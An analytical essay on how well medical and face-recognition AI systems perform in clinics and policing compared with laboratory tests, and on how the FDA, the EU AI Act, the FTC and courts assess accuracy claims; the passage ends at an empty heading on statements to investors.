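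Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested deep-learning software on archived photographs from the national screening programme. The software detected 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, while the programme's own graders detected 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, at 96% compared with 98%.

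Those scores leave out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) that the software, the grader or both considered too poor to judge. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that this may have inflated the software's performance. They also had specialists settle mainly the cases on which the software and the grader disagreed. After checking a sample of the agreed cases and adjusting for the errors in it, they estimated the software's sensitivity at 86%, down from 97%, and the graders' at 61%.

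For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used Google's eye-screening software in 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

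Many of the rejections may have been correct. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs whose quality the software and the grader had judged differently, and agreed with the software 71% of the time. The problem was partly that the clinics had no easy way to handle the photographs the software rejected. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists, with no change to the model, began reviewing these photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

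The archive test had given some warning, since 15% of its photographs were ungradable, but it couldn't show what a rejection would cost a patient. Rejection rates also depend heavily on who takes the pictures and where. MDedge describes a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, which used a trained photographer. (The patients may have differed too.)

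The software remained fairly accurate in Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image, and specificity was about 95% for both. But the sites referred 31.5% of patients, some because of ungradable images or poor eyesight. A comment on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists unanswered questions, including whether an instant result makes patients more likely to follow up a referral.

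### Results from 600,000 patients in India

The same software, called ARDA, has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on one photograph from each of 4,537 patients, sampled at random about once a quarter from 45 sites. Three ophthalmologists graded every photograph. On the gradable photographs, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. Because only 3.7% of patients had retinopathy at those stages, about half of ARDA's alarms for them were correct.

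The screening referred all 146 patients in the sample whom the ophthalmologists considered advanced cases. ARDA graded four of them as moderate, but that grade also led to a referral. With no misses in 146 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2%. Among patients with sight-threatening disease more broadly, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% were not referred.

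As in Thailand, ungradable photographs were common. ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs and the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%, so ARDA rejected at least 351 that the ophthalmologists could read. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 but only 14.9% from younger patients. A clinic with mostly elderly patients should therefore expect a rejection rate above the 20.9% average.

The 97.0% sensitivity also depends on how rejected photographs are counted. The published percentages fit 130 advanced cases detected out of 134, so ARDA probably rejected the photographs of the other 12 advanced cases. Sensitivity falls to 89% if those 12 count as undetected, and is 97.3% if they count as referred, which is what happened to the patients. All three figures are defensible, and a vendor should state which one its claim uses.

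Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which the three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest. They estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with advanced disease. ARDA won't have saved all of them from blindness, because some won't have followed up the referral, and ophthalmologists would have found others anyway, since they also examined patients or reviewed their cases at the hospitals and vision centres in the study. The study is good evidence about performance in use, but it didn't measure benefit. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on AI eye screening has the same limitation.

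### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Swedish researchers came much closer to measuring benefit in MASAI, a trial of AI-supported breast screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

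The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
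|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which the researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI support was no more than 20% higher than with standard screening. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the result met the non-inferiority criterion, though narrowly.

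ecancer reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Femtech Insider relayed a similar claim from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, Transpara. The trial doesn't establish that. Its interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the difference amounts to about 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. ScreenPoint also cites 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, which comes from 43 cases in one group and 59 in the other. If AI support made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten.

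The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031) but is less direct evidence of benefit. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. Working back from the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%, even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. Finding more cancers helps only if some of the extra ones would otherwise have done harm. The trial didn't measure deaths, but sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

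An earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. Together, the results support the claim that Transpara can reduce this work in a Swedish programme that normally uses two readers, without raising interval cancers by more than 20%. This is the strongest case in medical imaging for basing a claim about a system on outcomes in the setting where it will be used.

The Swedish result for Transpara doesn't apply to other products, or to Transpara reading mammograms without a radiologist. It is also weak support for using the software where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in most American clinics, because there is no second reading to save and the software would have to improve on one reading instead of two. Even another two-reader programme should check that the risk scores are similar on images from its own machines. It could start by measuring the share of mammograms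 the software sends to two readers, which requires no diagnoses. If that share is half what it was in Sweden, the programme has reason to investigate before reducing anyone's workload.

### General vision-language models in clinics

ARDA and Transpara each do a narrow task. There is much less evidence from routine care for general vision-language models, which a doctor can ask about almost any image. Google Research and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are testing AMIE, a research system that can interpret medical images. They are exploring whether it can take a patient's history before a visit and flag urgent symptoms, which would be useful but wouldn't show that it can read a scan.

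Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on tests with text in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers used them to work out what was wrong in a described case, accuracy fell below 35%, worse than with a Google search, because of how the volunteers prompted them. A vision-language model could fail in a similar way if a patient photographs the wrong part of a rash or doesn't mention that it appeared after a new drug. A benchmark with well-framed pictures would miss this.

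### Recalls of medical AI

Regulators' recall records cover far more products than any trial, but they contain less detail about each one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the largest category, with 109 recalls.

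The researchers counted each combination of recall number and device separately, so one fault could appear several times in the total of 109. A measurement error also needn't involve an image, so the total isn't the number of misread images. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A later study makes the link look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing study information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). The researchers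 conclude that there is an association, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower rate. The two studies used different methods and definitions, and both included few recalled devices.

Neither analysis, as published, adjusts for how much hospitals used each device. A widely used device has many more chances to reveal a fault. This could help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may sell more units and have larger complaint departments.

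Some device problems start with user error. Ren, Fraser and colleagues estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall rate of others, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes no difference. If many users make the same mistake, the maker may still be responsible for a confusing screen or poor instructions.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

The best-known cases in which a system's error and its users' conduct both contributed to a wrongful arrest involve face recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A search using a still from the shop's video had returned his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. In 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking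 after a search returned her photograph and the victim picked her out of a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

In each case, the software wrongly returned an innocent person who resembled the one in the image. Tests of searches in large galleries had made that error predictable. But people decided that a resemblance justified an arrest. The police could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, or asked witnesses whether the carjacker was pregnant.

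The software had already selected someone who looked like the culprit, which made a witness more likely to choose that person, so the photographic line-ups were not the independent confirmation they probably seemed to be. Suppose that searches lead police to 600 guilty people and 100 innocent lookalikes, and that witnesses pick out 80% of the guilty. If witnesses picked out only 10% of the innocent suspects, as they might if those suspects had no special resemblance to the culprit, they would identify 480 guilty people and ten innocent ones, so 2% of identifications would be wrong. If they pick out half of the lookalikes, they identify 50 innocent people, and 9% of identifications are wrong. A more accurate matcher would reduce the number of lookalikes who reach a line-up, but the police would still be giving the line-up too much weight.

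The known arrests can't show how often this happens. A case becomes public only if the defendant learns that police used face recognition, which they don't always disclose, and someone establishes that the match was wrong. The number of searches police ran is also unknown, and it matters because one wrongful arrest in 2,000 searches would be a much worse record than three in 100,000.

### What an incident count needs

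In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues explain what it takes to turn such counts into evidence of how well a system performs. Their example is automated driving. California made companies report each time a test car's automated system disengaged, along with the miles driven, and people have used the reports to compare companies. But one company may test on quiet roads and another in city traffic, so a lower rate doesn't show which car is safer. Crash counts have the further problem that a company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes.

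The proposed "evaluation contract" is a written statement of what must be true before operational data can support a comparison. It covers five ways the data can fail to match the claim. The last column of the table applies each one to police face searches.

| Mismatch | What the contract must specify | Police face searches |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the recorded event measures it | A wrongful arrest reflects both the matcher and the detective |
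| Exposure | The number of opportunities for the event | Searches run, and how many were for people outside the gallery |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | Shop-camera stills or sharp portraits |
| Capture | How people record and classify events | Whether police disclose searches and follow up errors |
| Governance | Who holds the data and who chose the comparison | A force or vendor reporting on itself |

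The exposure row gives the denominator. The comparison also needs a baseline, which for face searches might be the rate of wrongful arrests in similar cases where police relied on eyewitnesses alone. Without that baseline, even an accurate rate for the software can't show whether police would make fewer mistakes if they didn't use it.

The Independent Variable's *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) quotes a Reuters investigation into TruDi, a surgical navigation system. The device was on the market for about three years before its maker added AI, and the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in that time. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

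The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed and there is no count of operations, so they can neither establish nor rule out a link between the AI and injuries. If surgeons performed about 12 times as many operations with TruDi in the second period, the rate of reports would be unchanged. Publicity or lawsuits can also prompt more reports. Integra LifeSciences, the company now behind the device, says there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

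*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* is a position paper, and nobody has shown that drawing up such a contract leads to better decisions. Lin, Guo and colleagues say more research is needed on how well the contract transfers beyond driving. The Indian eye-screening study already meets many of the contract's requirements. Its random samples supply a denominator, it names the sites and cameras, and it describes how ophthalmologists graded the photographs. It lacks a group of similar patients screened without ARDA, and Google employees co-wrote it. Lin, Guo and colleagues see this last problem as common, because the company that runs a system often has the best data on it and the strongest interest in the result. They recommend outside audits and replication instead of excluding the company.

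They also advise deciding what to record before a system goes into use. A hospital that doesn't log rejected images from the first day may never be able to work out how many patients its software turned away.

### Where field results matched earlier tests

For sight-threatening eye disease, the earlier results wouldn't have badly misled a buyer, because the results from clinics are close to them. The table uses the studies of Google's software that Brant and colleagues compare with their own study.

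| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Thai records, first screening (2020) | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thai records, second screening (2020) | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| Thai clinics, live use (2022) | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian sites, live use (2025) | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The fall in specificity means about 50 false positives per 1,000 people without the disease, instead of 20. A clinic that planned its specialist appointments around the earlier figure would have had too few. Different settings or definitions could explain some of the change.

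Breast screening is a second case in which a model's results in clinics agreed with its results on archived images. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a clinic test of Google's mammography model. The model had higher sensitivity than the first human reader and statistically equivalent specificity, as it had on archived mammograms. However, the researchers followed up after three months, which is too soon to catch most interval cancers.

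These agreements come from a few products whose makers let researchers publish the results. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large report on any approved eye-screening AI after its release. A company whose product did badly in use would have less reason to publish, so the published record probably makes earlier tests look more reliable than they are.

The clearest conflicts involve things the earlier tests left out. The Thai archive study dropped ungradable photographs from its scores, and rejected photographs then caused much of the trouble in the clinics. The chatbots did well until members of the public had to describe the problem to them. Laboratory tests of face matchers don't include a detective deciding what to do with the name the system returns. Live cameras in Essex found far fewer people in a field experiment than in a laboratory test.

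The earlier tests of these products used real medical images, so they do not show whether artificial distortions predict failures in use. Google could have tested this at the Thai clinics. Before installing the software there, it could have darkened and blurred archive photographs in steps and recorded how many the software rejected at each step. A few hundred photographs taken by the clinics' nurses, in the rooms where they would work, would then have shown which steps matched real conditions and whether the predicted rejection rate was close to a fifth.

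## How regulators, courts and financial supervisors judge accuracy claims

The applicable law determines whether a company must run tests like these before it sells a product. Medical regulators make the manufacturer prove its case before sale. Authorities that police advertising and statements to investors usually act afterwards and carry most of the burden of proof. The table shows who must prove what, and whether each set of rules calls for a test on data unlike the training data.

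| Area | Who must show what | When | Test on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, that the device is safe and effective or equivalent to one already on sale | Before sale | Recommended in draft guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, that accuracy and robustness suit the intended purpose | Before sale, once the duties apply | Relevant but not named |
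| US federal advertising law | The company must have evidence for its claim, and the agency must prove that it didn't | Usually after sale | Relevant if the claim covers such data |
| Texas consumer law | The state, that a claim was false or misleading | After sale | Relevant |
| Expert evidence in US federal courts | The party offering the evidence, that it is probably reliable | Before the jury hears it | Relevant |
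| UK police use of face recognition | The force, that it took reasonable steps to check for bias | Before and during use | Relevant |
| US securities law | The regulator, that a statement to investors was false or misleading | After the statement | Absent from the main cases |
| US bank guidance on models (2011) | The bank, that it has validated the models it uses | Before and during use | Recommended |

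### What the FDA asks of test data

In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,250 authorised AI-enabled devices, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Most manufacturers obtain authorisation by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the FDA often judges a new X-ray tool against an older one. For riskier devices, and new kinds that have no equivalent, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

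FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the fullest account of the test evidence the agency wants, but it is a non-binding draft and "not for implementation". Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A year earlier, FDA had it on the B-list of documents it will publish if resources permit.

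In the draft, the FDA recommends external validation on data that the developers can't access. One reason is that models can learn shortcuts. If every training photograph of a skin cancer includes a ruler, a model may learn to detect rulers instead of cancer, and test images with the same rulers won't reveal the problem.

The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing at three sites can easily miss an uncommon problem. If one hospital in five has a scanner on which the software fails, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of three randomly chosen hospitals has one.

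Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A specific claim about a group requires a sample large enough to support it statistically. Without such a claim, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients, so the manufacturer has less reason to test more. Suppose a test includes 20 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays and the software finds 18. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on those machines runs from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether the software performs poorly on them.

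For the main result, the manufacturer should set its pass mark before the study and compare it with the lower end of the confidence interval rather than the observed score. Suppose the pass mark is 90% sensitivity and the software detects 94% of cases. The software passes if the study has 300 cases, because the interval is about 91% to 96%, but fails if it has only 100, because the interval widens to about 87% to 97%. The manufacturer also has to explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells.

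The draft gives less attention to artificial faults. It recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. It mentions that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise, particularly in phone apps that use the built-in camera. But it doesn't specify which faults to test or how severe they should be, so a manufacturer could meet this recommendation by testing mild blur that its software handles easily.

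A failed subgroup test can limit the uses for which a manufacturer may sell a medical device. The FDA notes that poor performance in a group could make the device unsafe for that group and reduce the population it is intended for. A warning label is not always enough, because telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control it.

### How the FDA would count rejected images

The FDA draft addresses a problem seen in the Thai and Indian eye clinics, where software refused to grade about a fifth of photographs. It describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images as poor quality. That app may look more accurate only because it has discarded difficult cases.

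To put numbers on this, suppose each app receives photographs of 100 people with the disease.

| | Strict app | Lenient app |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Cases detected | 76 of 80 | 85 of 95 |
| Sensitivity on accepted photographs | 95% | 89% |
| Sensitivity if every rejection counts as a miss | 76% | 85% |

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and a worst-case analysis like the one in the last row. The worst case can be worse than what happens to patients, because the Indian eye clinics referred those whose photographs the software rejected. But with this analysis, a manufacturer can't raise its score by rejecting more photographs.

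What counts as a device's performance also depends on whether a doctor or the software makes the decision. For software that helps a doctor interpret images, the main evidence is typically a study comparing how doctors perform with and without it.

### What authorised devices disclose

The FDA sees each manufacturer's evidence, but buyers usually see only a short public summary. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices that the agency authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries of 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. Ninety-three devices had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. To show why testing at several sites matters, Wu and colleagues trained models on one hospital's data to detect collapsed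 lungs and found that the models performed worse at other hospitals.

A later audit, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024), found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43%).

Neither audit shows that the missing tests never took place, because a manufacturer may have given the FDA results that the summary leaves out. But a hospital can't see those results, so it can't rely on them. In its draft, the FDA recommends that a device's labelling list its test sites, sample size, results by subgroup and known limitations, with a confidence interval for every performance estimate. If manufacturers followed that advice, a hospital could check whether the test covered patients and scanners like its own.

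### Plans for updating a model

A test result applies to the version tested, so an update raises the question of whether the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for specified future changes in advance. The agency issued FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December of that year, and FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents* dates the current version to 18 August 2025. Such a plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

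1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the method for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

Suppose the maker of the collapsed-lung software wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its plan could require that, for each version, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is at least 90% on cases from three hospitals that supplied no training data, and that the version does no worse than the previous one on portable X-rays. Only a version that met both conditions could go on sale without a new submission.

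If the manufacturer uses the same test cases every year, it will gradually learn which changes raise the score, and the test will become less independent, so a sound plan would add new cases for each update. Plans also suit changes that the manufacturer controls, but a company that builds its product on another firm's vision-language model may have little say over when that model changes.

### Generative AI that reads images

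Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation in the United States, but software that analyses medical images is not. A tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings may be exempt, while one that reads the X-ray is likely to be regulated. The FDA kept this distinction in its January 2026 guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The day after issuing the guidance, the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

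Intended use also matters, so a company that makes no medical claims for its general chatbot can argue that it isn't selling a medical device, even if some customers upload their scans.

Vision-language models are harder to test than software that looks for one condition because they accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar inputs. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper "sets no current regulatory expectations", according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

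The agency suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first, benchmarking, takes place outside the clinic. Digital Health Insights compares it to a board exam and lists five areas: clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety, communication and generalisability. The second, clinical confirmation, could range from a test on existing patient data, through shadow deployment, to a prospective trial. In shadow deployment, the system typically runs on live cases without affecting anyone's care.

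An exam is a reasonable first filter, but GPT-5 could answer most of one journal's picture quizzes without the pictures. The benchmarking stage would at least need to include swapped or missing images and keep its questions private. Generalisability is the area closest to an out-of-distribution test. The second stage matters far more for a claim about performance in a given hospital.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The argument for doing so is that no test before sale can cover every question users will ask. The argument against is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and only if someone establishes the correct diagnosis. That may take days for a missed collapsed lung and years for a missed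 early cancer. The TEMPO pilot programme already lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation requirements, MedTech Dive reports.

In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review. It doesn't mean the FDA has found the device accurate, so a vendor that cites it as evidence of accuracy is misusing it.

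### The EU duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act also puts the burden on a system's developer, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. The Act lists police searches for unknown faces as high-risk, and X-ray software usually qualifies because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The list excludes one-to-one identity checks, such as a bank's comparison of a selfie with a passport. A tool that copies figures from company accounts wouldn't normally be high-risk either.

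Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but doesn't define that level. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 9 requires tests before sale against measures and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, so in effect a system must meet its provider's own thresholds before it can be sold.

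Under Article 15 of the Act, systems should be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment. These could reasonably include a dirty lens or a new scanner, though the Act doesn't mention out-of-distribution tests by name. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances may be more useful. Blur is foreseeable in a still from a shop camera, and a provider that has never tested its face matcher on blurred images can hardly state how blur affects the matcher's accuracy.

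A good declaration would give separate figures for separate conditions, such as 96% sensitivity on upright X-rays and 80% on portable ones. A provider could instead give one average and add that "image quality may affect results". It will be unclear whether regulators accept that until they start enforcing the duty. A 2026 amendment postponed the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as police face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

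For searches of unknown faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. The check also gives limited protection against lookalikes, because two officers who compare the same pair are likely to make the same mistake.

### Advertising claims

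The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false or unsupported advertising for almost any product. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company that advertises a test result needs a test that supports it. Implied claims also need support. If hospitals would reasonably take "reads X-rays like a radiologist" to mean equal accuracy, the FTC can demand evidence of equal accuracy, though the phrase might pass as a vague boast in some settings.

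The FTC's case against Workado concerns text, but it is the plainest example of an out-of-distribution claim in US enforcement. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had presented the tool as suitable for many kinds of writing when the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. Independent testing had put its accuracy on general content at 53%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

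Workado's 98% accuracy claim failed because the company offered the tool for general use without adequate evidence for that use. The FTC didn't have to show that the figure was wrong for academic essays. "98% accurate on academic essays" might have been lawful if Workado had evidence for it. The same reasoning would apply to a maker that tests its software on upright adult X-rays and then advertises the result for "chest X-rays". The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making effectiveness claims without competent and reliable evidence.

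IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software, advertised that its software had zero gender or racial bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that the company had made altered copies of those images. Altered copies can make a model more tolerant of changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add new people to the training data.

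One reliable difference between groups is enough to refute a claim of zero bias. The National Physical Laboratory's tests found such differences in other vendors' products at some thresholds. IntelliVision would have had a better chance of supporting a claim that error rates differed by less than a stated amount for a given threshold and kind of photograph.

The order requires IntelliVision to test its software competently before making such claims again, and to keep records of the tests. Those records must cover the number and source of the images, the number of people in them, and any changes the testers made to produce other angles or lighting. The order doesn't require a test on degraded images, but anyone reviewing the records could see whether the company had run one.

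Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. The company denied this. If it advertises such figures in future, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor check them.

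To support the original figure of an error rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If its reviewers noticed only half of such errors, the same result would support only a rate below one in 50,000. A hospital given such a figure should ask how many outputs the company checked, who checked them and what they counted as severe.

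Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces settled, so no court decided whether the evidence against them was sufficient. The settlements bind only those companies, but others can use them to learn what regulators are likely to challenge.

### What courts require

In a US federal court, the party offering expert testimony must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated this burden explicitly since it was amended in December 2023. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider.

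When an image differs from those a method was tested on, the main issue is how the expert applied the method. Suppose a prosecutor offers a face match from a dark, blurred still and supports it with the matcher's 0.1% error rate on well-lit portraits. The defence can argue that the prosecution needs an error rate for images of similar quality. Rule 702 doesn't require a particular test, and judges differ in how strictly they apply it.

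The rule covers witnesses, so a party might avoid it by submitting a machine's output without an expert. A federal rules committee proposed a new Rule 707 in August 2025 to close that gap. The proposal would hold such output to the same standard as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. In a draft note, the committee suggested that judges consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. Both are effectively questions about distribution shift. If adopted, Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2027.

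State courts have their own rules. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a phone video that a video editor had sharpened with an AI tool. The prosecution's expert said the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The extra pixels were the tool's estimates of the scene, based on what it had learned from other videos. Washington requires scientific methods to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. The judge found that forensic video analysts hadn't accepted this one and excluded the enhanced version, though the jury could still see the original.

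An error rate might not have changed the decision in *Puloka*, because the test was general acceptance. It could matter a great deal in a court that applies Rule 702. An analyst could measure the error rate by reducing sharp videos of staged scenes to the quality of the phone video, running the tool on them and counting how often it removed or invented a detail, such as an object in someone's hand. *Puloka* is a single trial judge's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

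Many face searches never get this kind of scrutiny, because police use the result as a lead and prosecutors rely on a witness at trial. Before the defence can challenge a search, it has to find out that one took place. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about a face search, including the software's error rates.

### Duties on the organisations that use a system

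Customers can't always rely on a vendor's test to meet their own legal duties. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England held that a police force using live face recognition had failed in its duty, as a public body, to consider how its policies affect different groups. The vendor had declined to share details of its training data for commercial reasons, and the force had never properly checked, directly or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court didn't have to find that the software was biased, because the duty was to take reasonable steps to find out.

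That suggests a police force can't just accept a vendor's secret test. A test on recruited volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, gives a force much better evidence that it has met its duty, as long as the test uses the same software and threshold as the force.

The FTC made a similar argument about a private company in December 2023. It alleged that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and had often loaded it with poor-quality images from security cameras and phones. Staff then followed or accused innocent customers. According to the complaint, one vendor's contract expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years. The FTC based its case on unfair treatment of customers, so it didn't need to find a false claim about accuracy.

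Another response is to restrict what an organisation may do with a result. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, does this regardless of how accurate the software is. Detroit officers can't arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition search, or because a witness picked that person from a line-up that followed directly from one.

### Statements to investors

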